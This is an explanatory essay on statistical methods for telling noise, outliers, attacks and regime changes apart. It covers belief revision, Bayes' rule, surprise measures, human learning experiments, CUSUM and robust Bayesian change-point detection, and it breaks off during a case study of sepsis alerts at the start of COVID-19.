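# How an AI System Can Tell Noise, Attack, Contradiction and Regime Change Apart

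## Four explanations for a surprising observation

Forecasting programs, malware detectors, robots and language models all contain a model of the part of the world they deal with. This model, whether an explicit equation or regularities a neural network learned in training, makes some observations probable and others improbable. The surprise of an observation, in the most common technical sense, is how improbable it was under the system's model at the time. Every such system eventually receives a very surprising observation. It can ignore the observation, investigate it or change its model, and the right choice depends on what caused the observation.

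A surprising observation may be noise, which is random variation that carries no information about future observations. For example, a thermometer with a loose contact may give a single absurd reading. Statisticians call a single extreme observation from an unchanged source an outlier. The next readings will look like the earlier ones, so the system should give the outlier little or no weight.

An attack is an observation that someone chose or altered to make the system err. Discounting it is not enough, because the attacker can always send more. The operator should instead quarantine the observation by keeping it away from anything that learns and storing a copy as evidence. Quarantine also includes checking the provenance of other data from the same source (where they came from and who could have altered them).

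A regime change is a lasting change in the process that generates the observations, as when a shop's customers switch from cash to cards. The moment it happens is called the change point. Data from before the change point are misleading afterward, so the system has to relearn.

A contradiction is a conflict between an observation and something the system already believes, or between two sources. The system should respond by finding out which side is wrong.

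Confusing these explanations causes predictable errors. A system that mistakes an attack for a regime change learns whatever the attacker wants it to learn. If it dismisses a regime change as noise, it keeps making forecasts based on conditions that no longer hold.

Of the four terms, however, only contradiction describes what the system detects. Noise, attack and regime change are possible causes of a contradiction, as is a stored belief that was always false. Suppose a travel assistant has stored a museum's closing time as six, but a web page lists it as five. The page may contain a typing error (noise), a prankster may have edited it (attack), the museum may have shortened its hours (regime change), or the stored time may have been wrong from the start. Finding out whether the page or the stored time is wrong rules out two of these causes. If the stored time is wrong, it still matters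 whether it was ever right.

### Revising a belief and updating it

Logicians have studied that last question in detail. In 1985 Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed rationality postulates for changing a body of beliefs, known as the AGM postulates. One requires that the new fact follow from the changed beliefs. The computer scientists Katsuno and Mendelzon objected in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992, in Gärdenfors's *Belief Revision*) that no single set of postulates suits every application. They used "revision" for new information about a static world and "update" for bringing a knowledge base up to date after the world has changed, as when a payroll database records an employee's 5% raise.

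*A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno, 2024) gives an example in which revision and update lead to different conclusions from the same fact. Two rooms, A and B, each have a light that comes on when something moves inside and stays on until someone switches it off by hand. An agent outside believes that the lights are either both on or both off. If a camera shows that the light in B is on, and the agent is certain that nobody has entered either room, it should revise its beliefs and conclude that the light in A is on too, because the picture rules out both lights being off. If the agent instead watches a robot enter B, it should update its belief about B, where the light is now on whatever its earlier state, but it has learned nothing about A.

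The difference determines what else the travel assistant should doubt. If the museum shortened its hours last month, older records of visits at half past five remain correct, but if the entry was never right, those records are suspect, along with everything else from the same guidebook. Katsuno and Mendelzon separated such cases by attaching a time to every belief, so that a fact about today need not overwrite a fact about last month.

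Many real surprises call for both operations. Boutilier's *Generalized Update* (1995) describes a warehouse agent that believes, from yesterday's forecast, that it is snowing on Route 1, and so expects its trucks to be late. One truck arrives on time. The world has changed, since the truck is now there, but its arriving on time also suggests that it never snowed, in which case the agent should expect the other trucks on time too. A pure update operator has no natural way to reach that conclusion. It does even worse with a litmus test. If the agent believes that a beaker holds acid and the paper turns blue, update requires some extraordinary event, such as a switched beaker, because it has no way to correct a belief that was wrong from the start.

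To fix this, Boutilier ranks whole explanations. Each explanation consists of an initial condition, an event and its outcome, and each part gets a whole number for its implausibility, with 0 for the most plausible. The agent adds up the numbers for each explanation and believes whatever follows from the explanations with the lowest total. The agent can thus compare "it never snowed, and the truck drove normally" directly with "it snowed, and the truck sped through".

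Theorists disagree about how much revision and update differ. Friedman and Halpern (1994), in *A knowledge based framework for belief change part II*, found that Katsuno and Mendelzon's notion of update rests on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. Bonanno derives both operations from one semantics, in which revision differs only by satisfying stronger versions of two conditions. He agrees with Peppas and colleagues, who had found that revising and updating are much the same for a fixed set of beliefs. That result concerns the mathematics of the operators, and an agent outside the two rooms still needs to know whether anyone went in before it can choose between revising and updating.

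The theory has a larger gap for noise and attack. As Bonanno notes, theorists usually assume the new information is entirely reliable in both operations, so only the old belief can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes an alternative, semi-revision, which gives new information no priority for being new. The agent accepts a sentence that contradicts its beliefs if the sentence has more "epistemic value" than the beliefs it would displace, and otherwise rejects it. The agent can therefore reject a hoax or a misprint, but semi-revision doesn't specify where the epistemic value comes from.

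### Bayes' rule over causes

Probability theory has an answer to that. Boutilier points out that adding his ranks is the qualitative counterpart of multiplying probabilities, and the quantitative version is Bayes' rule with causes as the hypotheses:

P(cause | observation) = P(cause) × P(observation | cause) / P(observation)

The first factor on the right is the prior, the probability of the cause before the observation arrived. The second is the likelihood, which measures how strongly the cause predicts this observation. The denominator is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the causes on the list. Dividing by it makes the results, called posterior probabilities, add up to one.

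Forecasters have worked this way for half a century. In 1971 Harrison and Stevens explicitly modelled changes of trend, changes of slope and transients (short-lived disturbances), and used successive data points to calculate the probability of each. In 1983 Smith and West used a related method to monitor kidney-transplant patients, continually updating the probability that a change had occurred and identifying its type. West and Harrison (1986), in *Monitoring and adaptation in Bayesian forecasting models*, described a method that automatically rejects outliers and adapts the model to abrupt structural change. These methods deal with natural events. An attack can be added to the calculation as one more explanation, but its probabilities are the hardest to specify.

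Suppose a sensor's readings have long scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and it now reads 5. The record is long enough that we can set aside the possibility that the level was never 0. That leaves four causes, with illustrative priors of 0.969 for ordinary noise, 0.02 for an outlier, 0.01 for a change of level and 0.001 for an attack. An outlier or a new level could fall anywhere in a range of 100 units, so each gives a reading of 5 a probability density of 1/100. Now suppose an alarm goes off at 4 and an attacker wants to trip it without sending an absurd value. He aims for the band between 4 and 6, which is 2 units wide, so the density there is 1/2.

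| Cause | Prior | Density of a reading of 5 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 0.969 | 0.0000015 | 0.0000014 | 0.2% |
| Outlier | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 25% |
| Change of level | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 12% |
| Attack | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 62% |

An attack is the most probable explanation, although it is the rarest of the causes. Before the reading, an attack was twenty times less likely than an outlier, but an attack was fifty times more likely to produce this reading.

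Now the same sensor gives a second reading near 5. If the first was an outlier, the second must be another outlier that happens to land in the same place, with a density of 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.0002. If the level has changed, the second reading should fall near the first. Both readings scatter around the new level, so their difference has a standard deviation of √2, and the density is about 0.28. If an attacker is still aiming at the same band, the density is again 0.5. Multiplying these densities into the earlier products puts attack at about 90%, change at about 10% and an outlier far below 1%, so the second reading nearly rules out chance but is not evidence against an attack.

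An independent channel can distinguish the two remaining explanations, an attack and a real change. It is a source of evidence that does not share the first source's errors and that the same attacker cannot reach. Suppose a second instrument of the same quality, on its own wiring, also reads about 5. That reading is expected after a real change (density about 0.33). Under an attack the true level is still 0, so the second instrument would have to produce its own outlier near 5 (density about 0.0002). The probability of a real change therefore rises from 10% to more than 99%. If the second instrument had instead read about 0, the probability of an attack would have risen above 99.9%.

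All of this assumes that the attacker can't control the second instrument. If there is a one in a hundred chance that he can, the matching reading brings the probability of regime change to only about 88%. If the chance is one in ten, that probability is 42%, and attack is again the more likely explanation.

### How much the assumptions carry

The figures are only as reliable as the priors and the assumptions about the attacker. The following table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

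| Assumption | After one reading: outlier / change / attack | After a second reading near 5: change / attack |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 25% / 12% / 62% | 10% / 90% |
| Attack prior of 0.0001 | 57% / 28% / 14% | 53% / 47% |
| Attacker picks every reading at random from the 100 units | 64% / 32% / 3% | over 99% / under 1% |
| Attacker picks one level at random, then copies the sensor's normal scatter around it | 64% / 32% / 3% | 91% / 9% |
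| Attacker gains nothing from a reading near 5 | 66% / 33% / 0% | over 99% / 0% |

Dividing the attack prior by ten reduces a confident diagnosis of attack to about even odds. Nobody can measure that prior the way they measure the rate of loose contacts, because attackers respond to defences, and last year's attack frequency reflects the defences in place then.

The assumption about where the attacker aims matters just as much. A longer run of readings would expose the crude attacker in the first row, because his readings never leave his band, while a real change to a level of 5 would put about one reading in three outside it. An attacker who copies the sensor's scatter produces readings that look exactly like those after a real change, so the odds between the two explanations stay at the prior ratio of ten to one however many readings this sensor delivers.

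The list of causes is also an assumption. It omits a sensor jammed at 5, which would repeat its reading and disagree with the second instrument, just as an attacked sensor would. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed causes, so if the sensor had jammed, the 99.9% for attack would be badly wrong and the operator would look for an intruder instead of calling a technician.

### Measures of surprise

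Many systems compute one number for how surprising an observation is and react when it passes a threshold, without calculating probabilities for the possible causes. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects 18 definitions of such a number from neuroscience and machine learning and sorts them into four categories.

Prediction surprise measures the mismatch between a prediction and an observation. Its best-known form is Shannon surprise, the negative logarithm of the observation's probability. Under the ordinary model, using natural logarithms, a sensor reading of 5 has a Shannon surprise of about 13.4, compared with 0.9 for a reading of 0. The value is the same whether a loose contact, an intruder or a real shift produced the reading. Shannon surprise is also high for any very improbable event, even one that contradicts no expectation. *Balancing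 New against Old Information* (Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner, 2018) gives the example of a driver who parks next to a green BMW X3 with a 5 in its number plate. The event is very unlikely, but the driver feels no surprise because he or she expected nothing in particular.

Information-gain surprise measures how far an observation moves the system's beliefs. The standard version, Bayesian surprise, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the beliefs before and after. Faraji and his co-authors compare Shannon surprise to the puzzlement of hearing a joke, and Bayesian surprise to the enlightenment of then getting it. But Bayesian surprise fades with experience. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Mutual Information Surprise* that each new observation moves a well-supported belief less, so the system grows "stubborn" and may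 miss a rare but meaningful anomaly.

Confidence-corrected surprise, which Faraji et al. introduced, counters this by comparing the current belief with that of a naive observer who has seen only the new data point. The more committed a system is to its belief, the more surprising a conflicting observation is under this measure.

Change-point detection surprise comes closest to a diagnosis. The Bayes Factor surprise divides the probability of the observation under the prior belief, as if the system were starting afresh, by its probability under the current belief. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that the ideal learner in their model blends two beliefs. One integrates the new observation with all the old ones; the other resets to the prior and keeps only the new observation. The weight on the reset belief is

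γ = mS / (1 + mS), with m = p / (1 − p),

where S is the Bayes Factor surprise and p the prior probability of a change. For the sensor, S is 0.01 divided by 0.0000015, or about 6,700. With p at 0.01, γ comes to 98.5%. The system would all but discard its history on the strength of one reading, when the calculation over four causes put a change of level at 12%.

The formula is correct if the environment has either changed or stayed the same. It doesn't allow for an attacker or a separate source of outliers, so it treats every reading too extreme for ordinary noise as evidence of change. In the sensor example, the Bayes Factor surprise even ranks observations in the same order as plain improbability. Modirshanechi and colleagues show that it increases with Shannon surprise when the prior spreads its predictions evenly.

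Wang and colleagues object to both the Shannon and the Bayesian families because they judge one observation at a time. They instead track whether the estimated mutual information between a system's inputs and outputs, roughly how much one reveals about the other, grows as it should when data accumulate. Stalled or unexpected growth triggers a change in how the system samples, or a split into separate processes. In simulations, including one that mapped a shifting pollution field, this policy gave more accurate predictions than the classical measures. It can detect a pattern that no single reading contains, but it needs a further step to tell an intruder from a new regime.

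### What to believe, how to act, what to learn

A diagnosis feeds three decisions, and the same probabilities can point in different directions for each.

The first question is what the system should believe about the world now. After one reading of 5, outlier, attack and ordinary noise have a combined probability of about 88%. The true level is still near 0 under all three, so that is the best single guess. Averaging over all the causes would give a level of about 0.6, which none of them predicts.

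In the meantime, the system should weigh costs as well as probabilities when deciding how to act. Suppose the sensor measures pressure in a tank. Opening a relief valve wastes product worth 5, and ignoring a real rise costs 100. Opening the valve has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of a real rise exceeds 5%, so at 12% the system should open it even though the pressure is probably normal. But if the attacker wants the valve open, this rule lets him open it whenever he likes, wasting product worth 5 each time. If there is time, the system should read the second gauge first.

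The decision about what to learn permanently needs the most evidence because it is the hardest to undo. The system can revise a belief about the current pressure at the next reading, but a baseline that has absorbed a false reading distorts every later judgement. Planting data to cause this distortion is a standard form of attack, which security researchers call data poisoning. The learning rate is the fraction of a prediction error by which the system corrects its estimate. Faraji and colleagues describe the trade-off in setting it: averaging over many samples is normally best in a noisy but stable world, whereas the latest samples are the most informative after a structural change. Until the system can tell which case applies, it can store the reading without changing the baseline, then relearn once an independent channel has confirmed the change.

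The system should also choose which part of its model to correct. After confirming a change of level, it should set a new baseline. A confirmed outlier is a reason to raise the prior for outliers from that instrument, and a confirmed attack is a reason to raise the prior for attacks, but neither should change the estimate of the level.

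## A jumping target: telling noise from a change in the source

Without an attacker, a surprising observation is usually either an outlier or a sign that its source has changed. The two cases require opposite corrections. Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019), in *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, tested whether people can make both. Their 39 participants played a video game in which a cannon at the centre of a circle fired one ball per trial. Before each shot, players placed a shield on the circle where they expected the ball to land. The cannon was visible only during training, so in the test players had to infer its aim from where earlier balls had landed.

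In the change-point condition, the aim stayed fixed except on about 14% of trials, when it jumped to a random new angle. In the oddball condition, the aim drifted slightly from trial to trial, and about 14% of the balls landed at a random point unrelated to the aim. An extreme shot was therefore a regime change in the first condition and an outlier in the second. Each player completed 240 trials per condition, and the experimenters explained beforehand how the shots would be generated.

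Surprising shots raised the players' learning rate in the change-point condition and lowered it in the oddball condition, which is the right response in each. A regression of each shield movement on the preceding error gave a baseline learning rate of 0.58. Surprise had no consistent effect on this rate across the two conditions (a coefficient of 0.03), but the interaction between surprise and condition was large (0.71, p = 4 × 10⁻¹²).

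Nassar and colleagues also recorded the players' brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp. The P300, a positive voltage between roughly 300 and 700 milliseconds after the landing point appeared, was larger for extreme shots in both conditions. A larger P300 went with more learning in the change-point condition and less learning in the oddball condition. No EEG signal reliably distinguished change points from oddballs. The researchers conclude that the P300 reflects surprise, and that later processing increases or decreases learning in response, depending on the context. Their evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge, but it illustrates why a single surprise score can't set the learning rate.

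The players knew which condition they were in, so the experiment shows only that people can act on a diagnosis. It doesn't test whether they can make one from the shots alone, which is a harder question.

### The same surprise, two learning rates

The model that Nassar and colleagues used to define good play uses two quantities. One is relative uncertainty, τ, the share of the uncertainty about the next shot that comes from not knowing the aim rather than from the scatter of shots around it. After four shots from a fixed aim, for example, τ is 1/5. If the next shot is unremarkable, it should move the estimate by 1/5 of the error, which makes the estimate the average of all five shots.

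The other quantity, Ω, is the probability that the latest shot came from the rare process, either a new aim or an oddball, depending on the condition. Its formula is the one Modirshanechi and colleagues gave for γ, the weight on the reset belief. Here the prior p is the hazard rate, H, the probability of the rare event on any trial (0.14 in this task). S is the density of the landing point if every point on the circle is equally likely, divided by its density if the shot came from the expected aim. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* (Jepma, Murphy and colleagues, 2016) gives the same formula for a similar prediction task with change points.

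The learning rates follow by averaging over the two possibilities. If the aim has jumped, the earlier shots are useless and the estimate should move all the way to the new ball, a learning rate of 1. Otherwise the learning rate should be τ. For change points, the average is

α = Ω × 1 + (1 − Ω) × τ = Ω + τ(1 − Ω).

An oddball contains no information about the aim, so the learning rate should be 0 if the shot was an oddball and τ if it was not:

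α = Ω × 0 + (1 − Ω) × τ = τ(1 − Ω).

The learning rate is 0.92 for a suspected change point and 0.02 for a suspected oddball when Ω = 0.9 and τ = 0.2. The table below shows how the two rules diverge as the error grows, assuming τ is still 0.2 and shots scatter around the aim with a standard deviation of 10 degrees.

| Error | Ω | Correction if extremes are change points | Correction if extremes are oddballs |
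|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 2% | 2.1° | 2.0° |
| 20° | 6% | 4.9° | 3.8° |
| 30° | 32% | 13.6° | 4.1° |
| 40° | 88% | 36.3° | 0.9° |

The diagnosis hardly matters for small errors but becomes the most important factor beyond about 30 degrees. Above that size, a larger error in the oddball condition should produce a smaller correction.

A learner can misjudge any of the inputs to these rules, and each mistake leaves a different pattern. Nassar, Bruckner and colleagues (2016), in *Age differences in learning emerge from an insufficient representation of uncertainty*, simulated three faulty learners in a task with change points. The first was insensitive to surprise and learned too little from large errors. The second assumed too low a hazard rate and ignored moderately surprising observations. The third underestimated its own uncertainty and learned too little from small errors. When 57 younger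 and 57 older adults did the task, the older group's results best matched the third learner. The same comparison could help a developer find which setting in an adaptive program is wrong.

### Estimating noise and change together

Outside the laboratory, a system is rarely told how its data arise. *Formalizing the Function of Anterior Insula in Rapid Adaptation* (Bossaerts, 2018) describes an experiment in which people had to predict the position of a moving target. The target occasionally made large jumps, which were permanent in one condition and reversed on the next trial in the other. People distinguished the two within a few trials, but imperfectly. Their learning rate was about 80% of the optimum after permanent jumps and about three times the optimum after temporary ones.

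Bossaerts suggests that people rely on the correlation between successive errors. If successive errors tend to have the same sign, the estimate is lagging behind the target and the learning rate should rise. If they tend to alternate in sign, the estimate is overshooting and the learning rate should fall.

Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, developed a fuller treatment. They call the variance of the noise in each observation stochasticity (s), and the variance of the steps by which the true value itself changes volatility (v). If a learner knows both, the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity, gives the best learning rate:

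α = (w + v) / (w + v + s),

where w is the learner's remaining uncertainty from earlier trials. Volatility raises the learning rate and stochasticity lowers it.

Larger steps in the true value and more noise both make the data more variable. Each observation is the true value plus noise, so the difference between two successive observations is one step in the true value, plus the new noise, minus the old noise. Its variance is v + 2s, where v is the variance of the step and s is the variance of the noise. A learner that measures only the size of these differences can't distinguish an increase in v from an increase in s.

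The order of the jumps helps distinguish noise from volatility. Noise affects only one reading, so the next one tends to rebound, but a step in the true value persists. Two successive differences share one noise term with opposite signs, so their covariance is −s, and volatility does not affect it. Negating the covariance gives s, and subtracting 2s from the variance of the differences leaves v.

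Suppose a volatile source has v = 2.5 and s = 1, and a noisy one has v = 0.5 and s = 2. The differences between successive observations have a variance of 4.5 in both cases, but the correlation between one difference and the next is −0.22 for the volatile source and −0.44 for the noisy one. Once the Kalman filter has settled, the best learning rate is 0.77 for the volatile source and 0.39 for the noisy one.

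That calculation needs a long record in which v and s stay constant. Piray and Daw handle changing values with a particle filter, which keeps a set of candidate pairs of volatility and stochasticity, runs a Kalman filter for each pair, and gives more weight to the pairs that best predicted the latest observation. About 100 candidates were enough in practice.

Piray and Daw then disabled one half of the model at a time. A learner that treated stochasticity as small and constant attributed extra noise to volatility, so its learning rate rose when it should have fallen. A learner that treated volatility as small and constant made the reverse mistake and learned more slowly when the world changed faster. Simulations in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* show the same two reversals. Many earlier models estimated volatility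 but took the noise level as given, so they make the first mistake whenever the noise level changes.

Some animal experiments fit this account. Animals rewarded after only half of a cue's presentations take longer to stop responding when the rewards end. A model that can infer only volatility predicts the opposite, because it attributes the irregular rewards to rapid change. In another experiment, a sudden change in what a light predicted sped up learning in healthy rats but slowed it in rats with damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in associative learning. Piray and Daw reproduced this reversal by disabling volatility inference in their model. They caution that many of the individual results may have other explanations.

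The evidence on people is more mixed. Piray and Daw proposed that anxious people fail to represent stochasticity and so mistake noise for a change in the source. *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* reports some noise-related shifts of this kind in people with more anxious traits, but participants in general did not learn more slowly when noise was high. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning (2025) likewise note that earlier work had found less evidence that people respond rationally to noise than to volatility. *Models of Dynamic Belief Updating in Psychosis*, a review by Katthagen, Fromm and colleagues (2022), found that people with schizophrenia or a tendency to delusions overestimated volatility overall, though the tasks and samples varied widely. Human behaviour is therefore a doubtful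 standard for an automated system, particularly in noisy conditions.

### CUSUM: accumulating evidence for a change

A learning rate suits a system that has to keep predicting. An engineer who supervises a machine often needs an alarm instead. The statistician E. S. Page published one of the most widely used methods, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), in 1954. For the sensor from the first section, an engineer who wants to detect a rise from 0 to 1 (one standard deviation) would apply it as follows:

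1. Score each reading x by the logarithm of its density after the change divided by its density before the change. For this sensor, the score is x − 0.5.
2. Add the score to a running sum.
3. If the sum falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold.

Before the change, the average score is −0.5, so the sum keeps returning to zero. Afterward, the average is +0.5 and the sum climbs. Resetting the sum to zero prevents a long quiet period from building up a deficit that would have to be made up after a real change.

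A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. A threshold of ln 1000, or about 6.9, guarantees an average of at least 1,000 observations between false alarms (for this sensor the true figure is roughly 6,000). At half a point per observation, detecting the change takes about 6.9 / 0.5, or roughly 14 observations. Raising the threshold to ln 10,000 increases the guaranteed average to at least 10,000 observations and adds fewer than five observations to the delay. A smaller shift of half a standard deviation takes much longer to detect, about 55 observations at the original threshold, even if the engineer has designed the score for a shift of that size.

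CUSUM is vulnerable to outliers because a single reading can add any amount to the sum. A reading of 7.5 adds 7.0 and sets off the alarm by itself. A simple remedy is to cap the amount each reading can add. With a cap of 2, an alarm requires at least four readings, and the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation grows by only about one observation.

*Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) confirms that cumulative-sum methods that assume normal or similarly well-behaved noise often perform poorly when the data contain outliers or when extreme values are common. For a single data stream, the paper derives lower bounds on the detection delay under these conditions and presents a procedure that is optimal relative to those bounds.

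### Bayesian online change-point detection

CUSUM needs a specified change to look for, and its output is an alarm. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) proposed a method that instead calculates the probability that the last change happened one observation ago, two observations ago and so on. Fearnhead and Liu independently had the same idea that year. The number of observations since the last change is called the run length. If changes occur every 250 observations on average, and a change is equally likely however long the current run has lasted, the hazard rate H is 1/250, or 0.004.

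For every new observation, the program goes through these steps:

1. It divides the probability of each possible run length in two. A share H goes to the hypothesis that a new run is beginning, and the rest goes to the hypothesis that the current run continues.
2. Under each hypothesis, it predicts the observation from the data in that run alone. A new run has no data yet, so its prediction comes from the prior.
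3. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the density that its prediction gave to the actual observation, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.
4. It adds the observation to the data for each run and forecasts the next one by averaging over all the run lengths.

*Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* describes ideal learning in the same order, in which the learner first allows for change and then weighs the observation. The rule with Ω and τ approximates the full method with less computation by compressing all the run lengths into one estimate with one uncertainty. In the full method, the list of run lengths grows with the data. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding the least probable run lengths once their combined probability falls below a limit such as 0.0001, which keeps the average computation per observation constant.

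The method's weakness is that, like γ, it has no separate explanation for outliers. With the same sensor and H at 0.004, a single reading of 5 therefore makes a new run 96% probable. If the next reading is back at 0, the probability that the old run never ended returns to about 96%.

The program doesn't recover from a reading of 10. The density of that reading under the old run is so small (about 10⁻²²) that, when the next reading is 0, the most probable history contains two change points, one on each side of the outlier. The program then discards its long record and starts again from a single reading. In this example, it begins to do this when the outlier is at about six standard deviations. *Bernstein Polynomial Processes for Continuous Time Change Detection* (2025) describes the same effect, in which two false change points may fit the data better than none if the outlier is far enough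 away.

Adams and MacKay demonstrated their method on 4,050 measurements of nuclear magnetic response taken while drilling a well, in which jumps in the average mark layers of rock. The most probable run lengths matched the visible jumps well. However, Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2018), in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*, point out that nearly everyone who used this data set, including Adams and MacKay, had removed the outliers first. A system that must react to each reading as it arrives cannot remove outliers beforehand.

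With the outliers left in, the standard method's most probable run length dropped to zero 145 times. If each drop counts as a change point, more than 90% of the detections are false. Even a more careful procedure, which finds the most probable set of change points over the whole series, wrongly labeled eight outliers as change points, and more than 40% of its detections were false.

### What the robust versions change

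Standard Bayesian updating penalizes a hypothesis by the observation's Shannon surprise under it, which has no upper limit, so a single extreme reading can outweigh any amount of earlier evidence. Knoblauch and colleagues replaced it with a penalty derived from the β-divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions:

penalty = C / (1 + β) − f^β / β.

Here f is the density of the observation, β is a small positive number, and C is the integral of f^(1+β) over all possible observations. As f approaches zero, the second term disappears and the penalty levels off at C / (1 + β). An observation's influence on the estimate first grows with its distance from the expected value and then declines, like the corrections for oddballs in the cannonball game. For a standard regression model, Knoblauch and colleagues prove that suitable settings prevent a single observation, however extreme,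 from making a change more probable than no change.

The table below shows how this affects the sensor example. Each entry is the probability, immediately after one extreme reading, that a new run has begun. The middle row gives the results of a different remedy, which keeps the standard penalty but assumes the noise follows Student's t distribution, whose heavier tails make extreme values less improbable.

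| Method | Reading of 5 | Reading of 10 | Reading of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal noise, standard penalty | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Student's t noise (4 degrees of freedom), standard penalty | 1.5% | 27% | 92% |
| Normal noise, β penalty (β = 0.15) | 6% | 13% | 13% |

Heavier tails help with moderate outliers but fail with extreme ones. In a related result, *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* (Fearnhead and Rigaill, 2016) proves that methods that choose change points by minimizing a total penalty withstand arbitrarily extreme outliers only if the penalty for each reading has an upper limit. The Bernstein paper nevertheless recommends heavy tails, partly because they keep the calculations simple. Knoblauch and colleagues found that heavy tails made little difference in their regression model, because the tails raised the density of an extreme reading under a new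 run as well as under the old one. The sensor example makes heavy tails look better than they are because it holds the density under a new run fixed.

Robustness slows detection somewhat. The β version assigns a 6% probability to a change after a single reading of 5, and about 87% after a second reading near 5. This delay is small if the alternative is a false alarm at every loose contact.

On the well data, the version by Knoblauch and colleagues mistook no outliers for change points and reduced the squared prediction error by 10%. They also tested it on nitrogen oxide levels from 29 monitoring stations in London, where it found one change point, corresponding to the introduction of the congestion charge in February 2003. By their count, more than 90% of the standard method's detections there were false. That percentage is uncertain because the air measurements come without a list of the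 true changes. The user also has to choose β. If it is too large, the program ignores useful observations, so Knoblauch and colleagues adjust it continually to improve the predictions.

The main drawback of the β penalty was slow computation, because it requires an approximation for every run length at every step. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch, 2023) instead uses a penalty based on the slope of the log density, weighted so that distant observations count for less. The program can update it exactly with simple algebra, and in the paper's experiments it ran more than ten times faster than the β version. On Dow Jones data from the day of the "Twitter flash crash" in April 2013, the standard method found three change points and the new one found none.

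These methods give an outlier less weight but don't label it as one. An operator deciding whether to replace a sensor needs to know which readings were outliers. The algorithm in *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) identifies them by treating the position of a possible outlier as an unknown, alongside the run length. For each of the most recent observations, it calculates how well the data fit if that observation is left out as an outlier. When the probability that an observation is an outlier passes a threshold, the algorithm removes it and continues from the corrected record. It can therefore reclassify a reading after the next few arrive.

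Some disturbances last longer than one reading but still end. A blocked sensor may give twenty consistent, wrong readings before someone clears it. Statisticians call such a stretch a collective anomaly, and *Bayesian online collective anomaly and change point detection in fine-grained time series* (2025) addresses it together with change points. A detector that only resists single outliers will report a change when the blockage begins and another when it ends. The basic Bayesian method then has to relearn the old level, because it assumes that each run's level is independent of earlier ones. A hidden Markov model avoids this by letting the source return to a previous state, for which the program has kept its estimates. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (2026) is an attempt to make such a model resistant to outliers as well.

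## A hospital sepsis alarm when COVID-19 arrived

A player in the cannonball game sees where each ball lands and can correct the estimate at once, but correct answers may take weeks to reach a hospital program that predicts an illness, and some never do. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital had to judge a surge of alarms before it had those answers.

The alarms came from the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a set threshold. Nurses reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

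Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in their letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, describe the alerts as spurious. They say the pandemic had changed the patient population and the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. They call this dataset shift, another name for distribution shift, which means that the data a model receives differ from its training data. The chair of the committee that shut the model down co-wrote the letter, but it contains no figures on how accurate the alerts were before or after the shift.

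In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. They aligned the hospitals' data by the date of the first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
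| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the three-week mark, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert began to rise before the number of alerts did because beds were emptying. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share from 9% to 14%, nearly half of the total increase. The rest came from about 400 additional alerts a day.

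### More sepsis, different patients or a poor model

Some of those additional alerts were probably correct, because COVID-19 can cause sepsis. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, examined stays at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. They found sepsis associated with the virus in 28.2% of stays with a positive COVID-19 test. Even when correct, alerts for viral sepsis could be of limited use, because many hospitals had built their sepsis response around bacterial infection.

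The mix of patients had also changed. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Wong and colleagues think these two changes are enough to explain why a higher share of patients had alerts. A model that worked exactly as before would have flagged a larger share of these patients.

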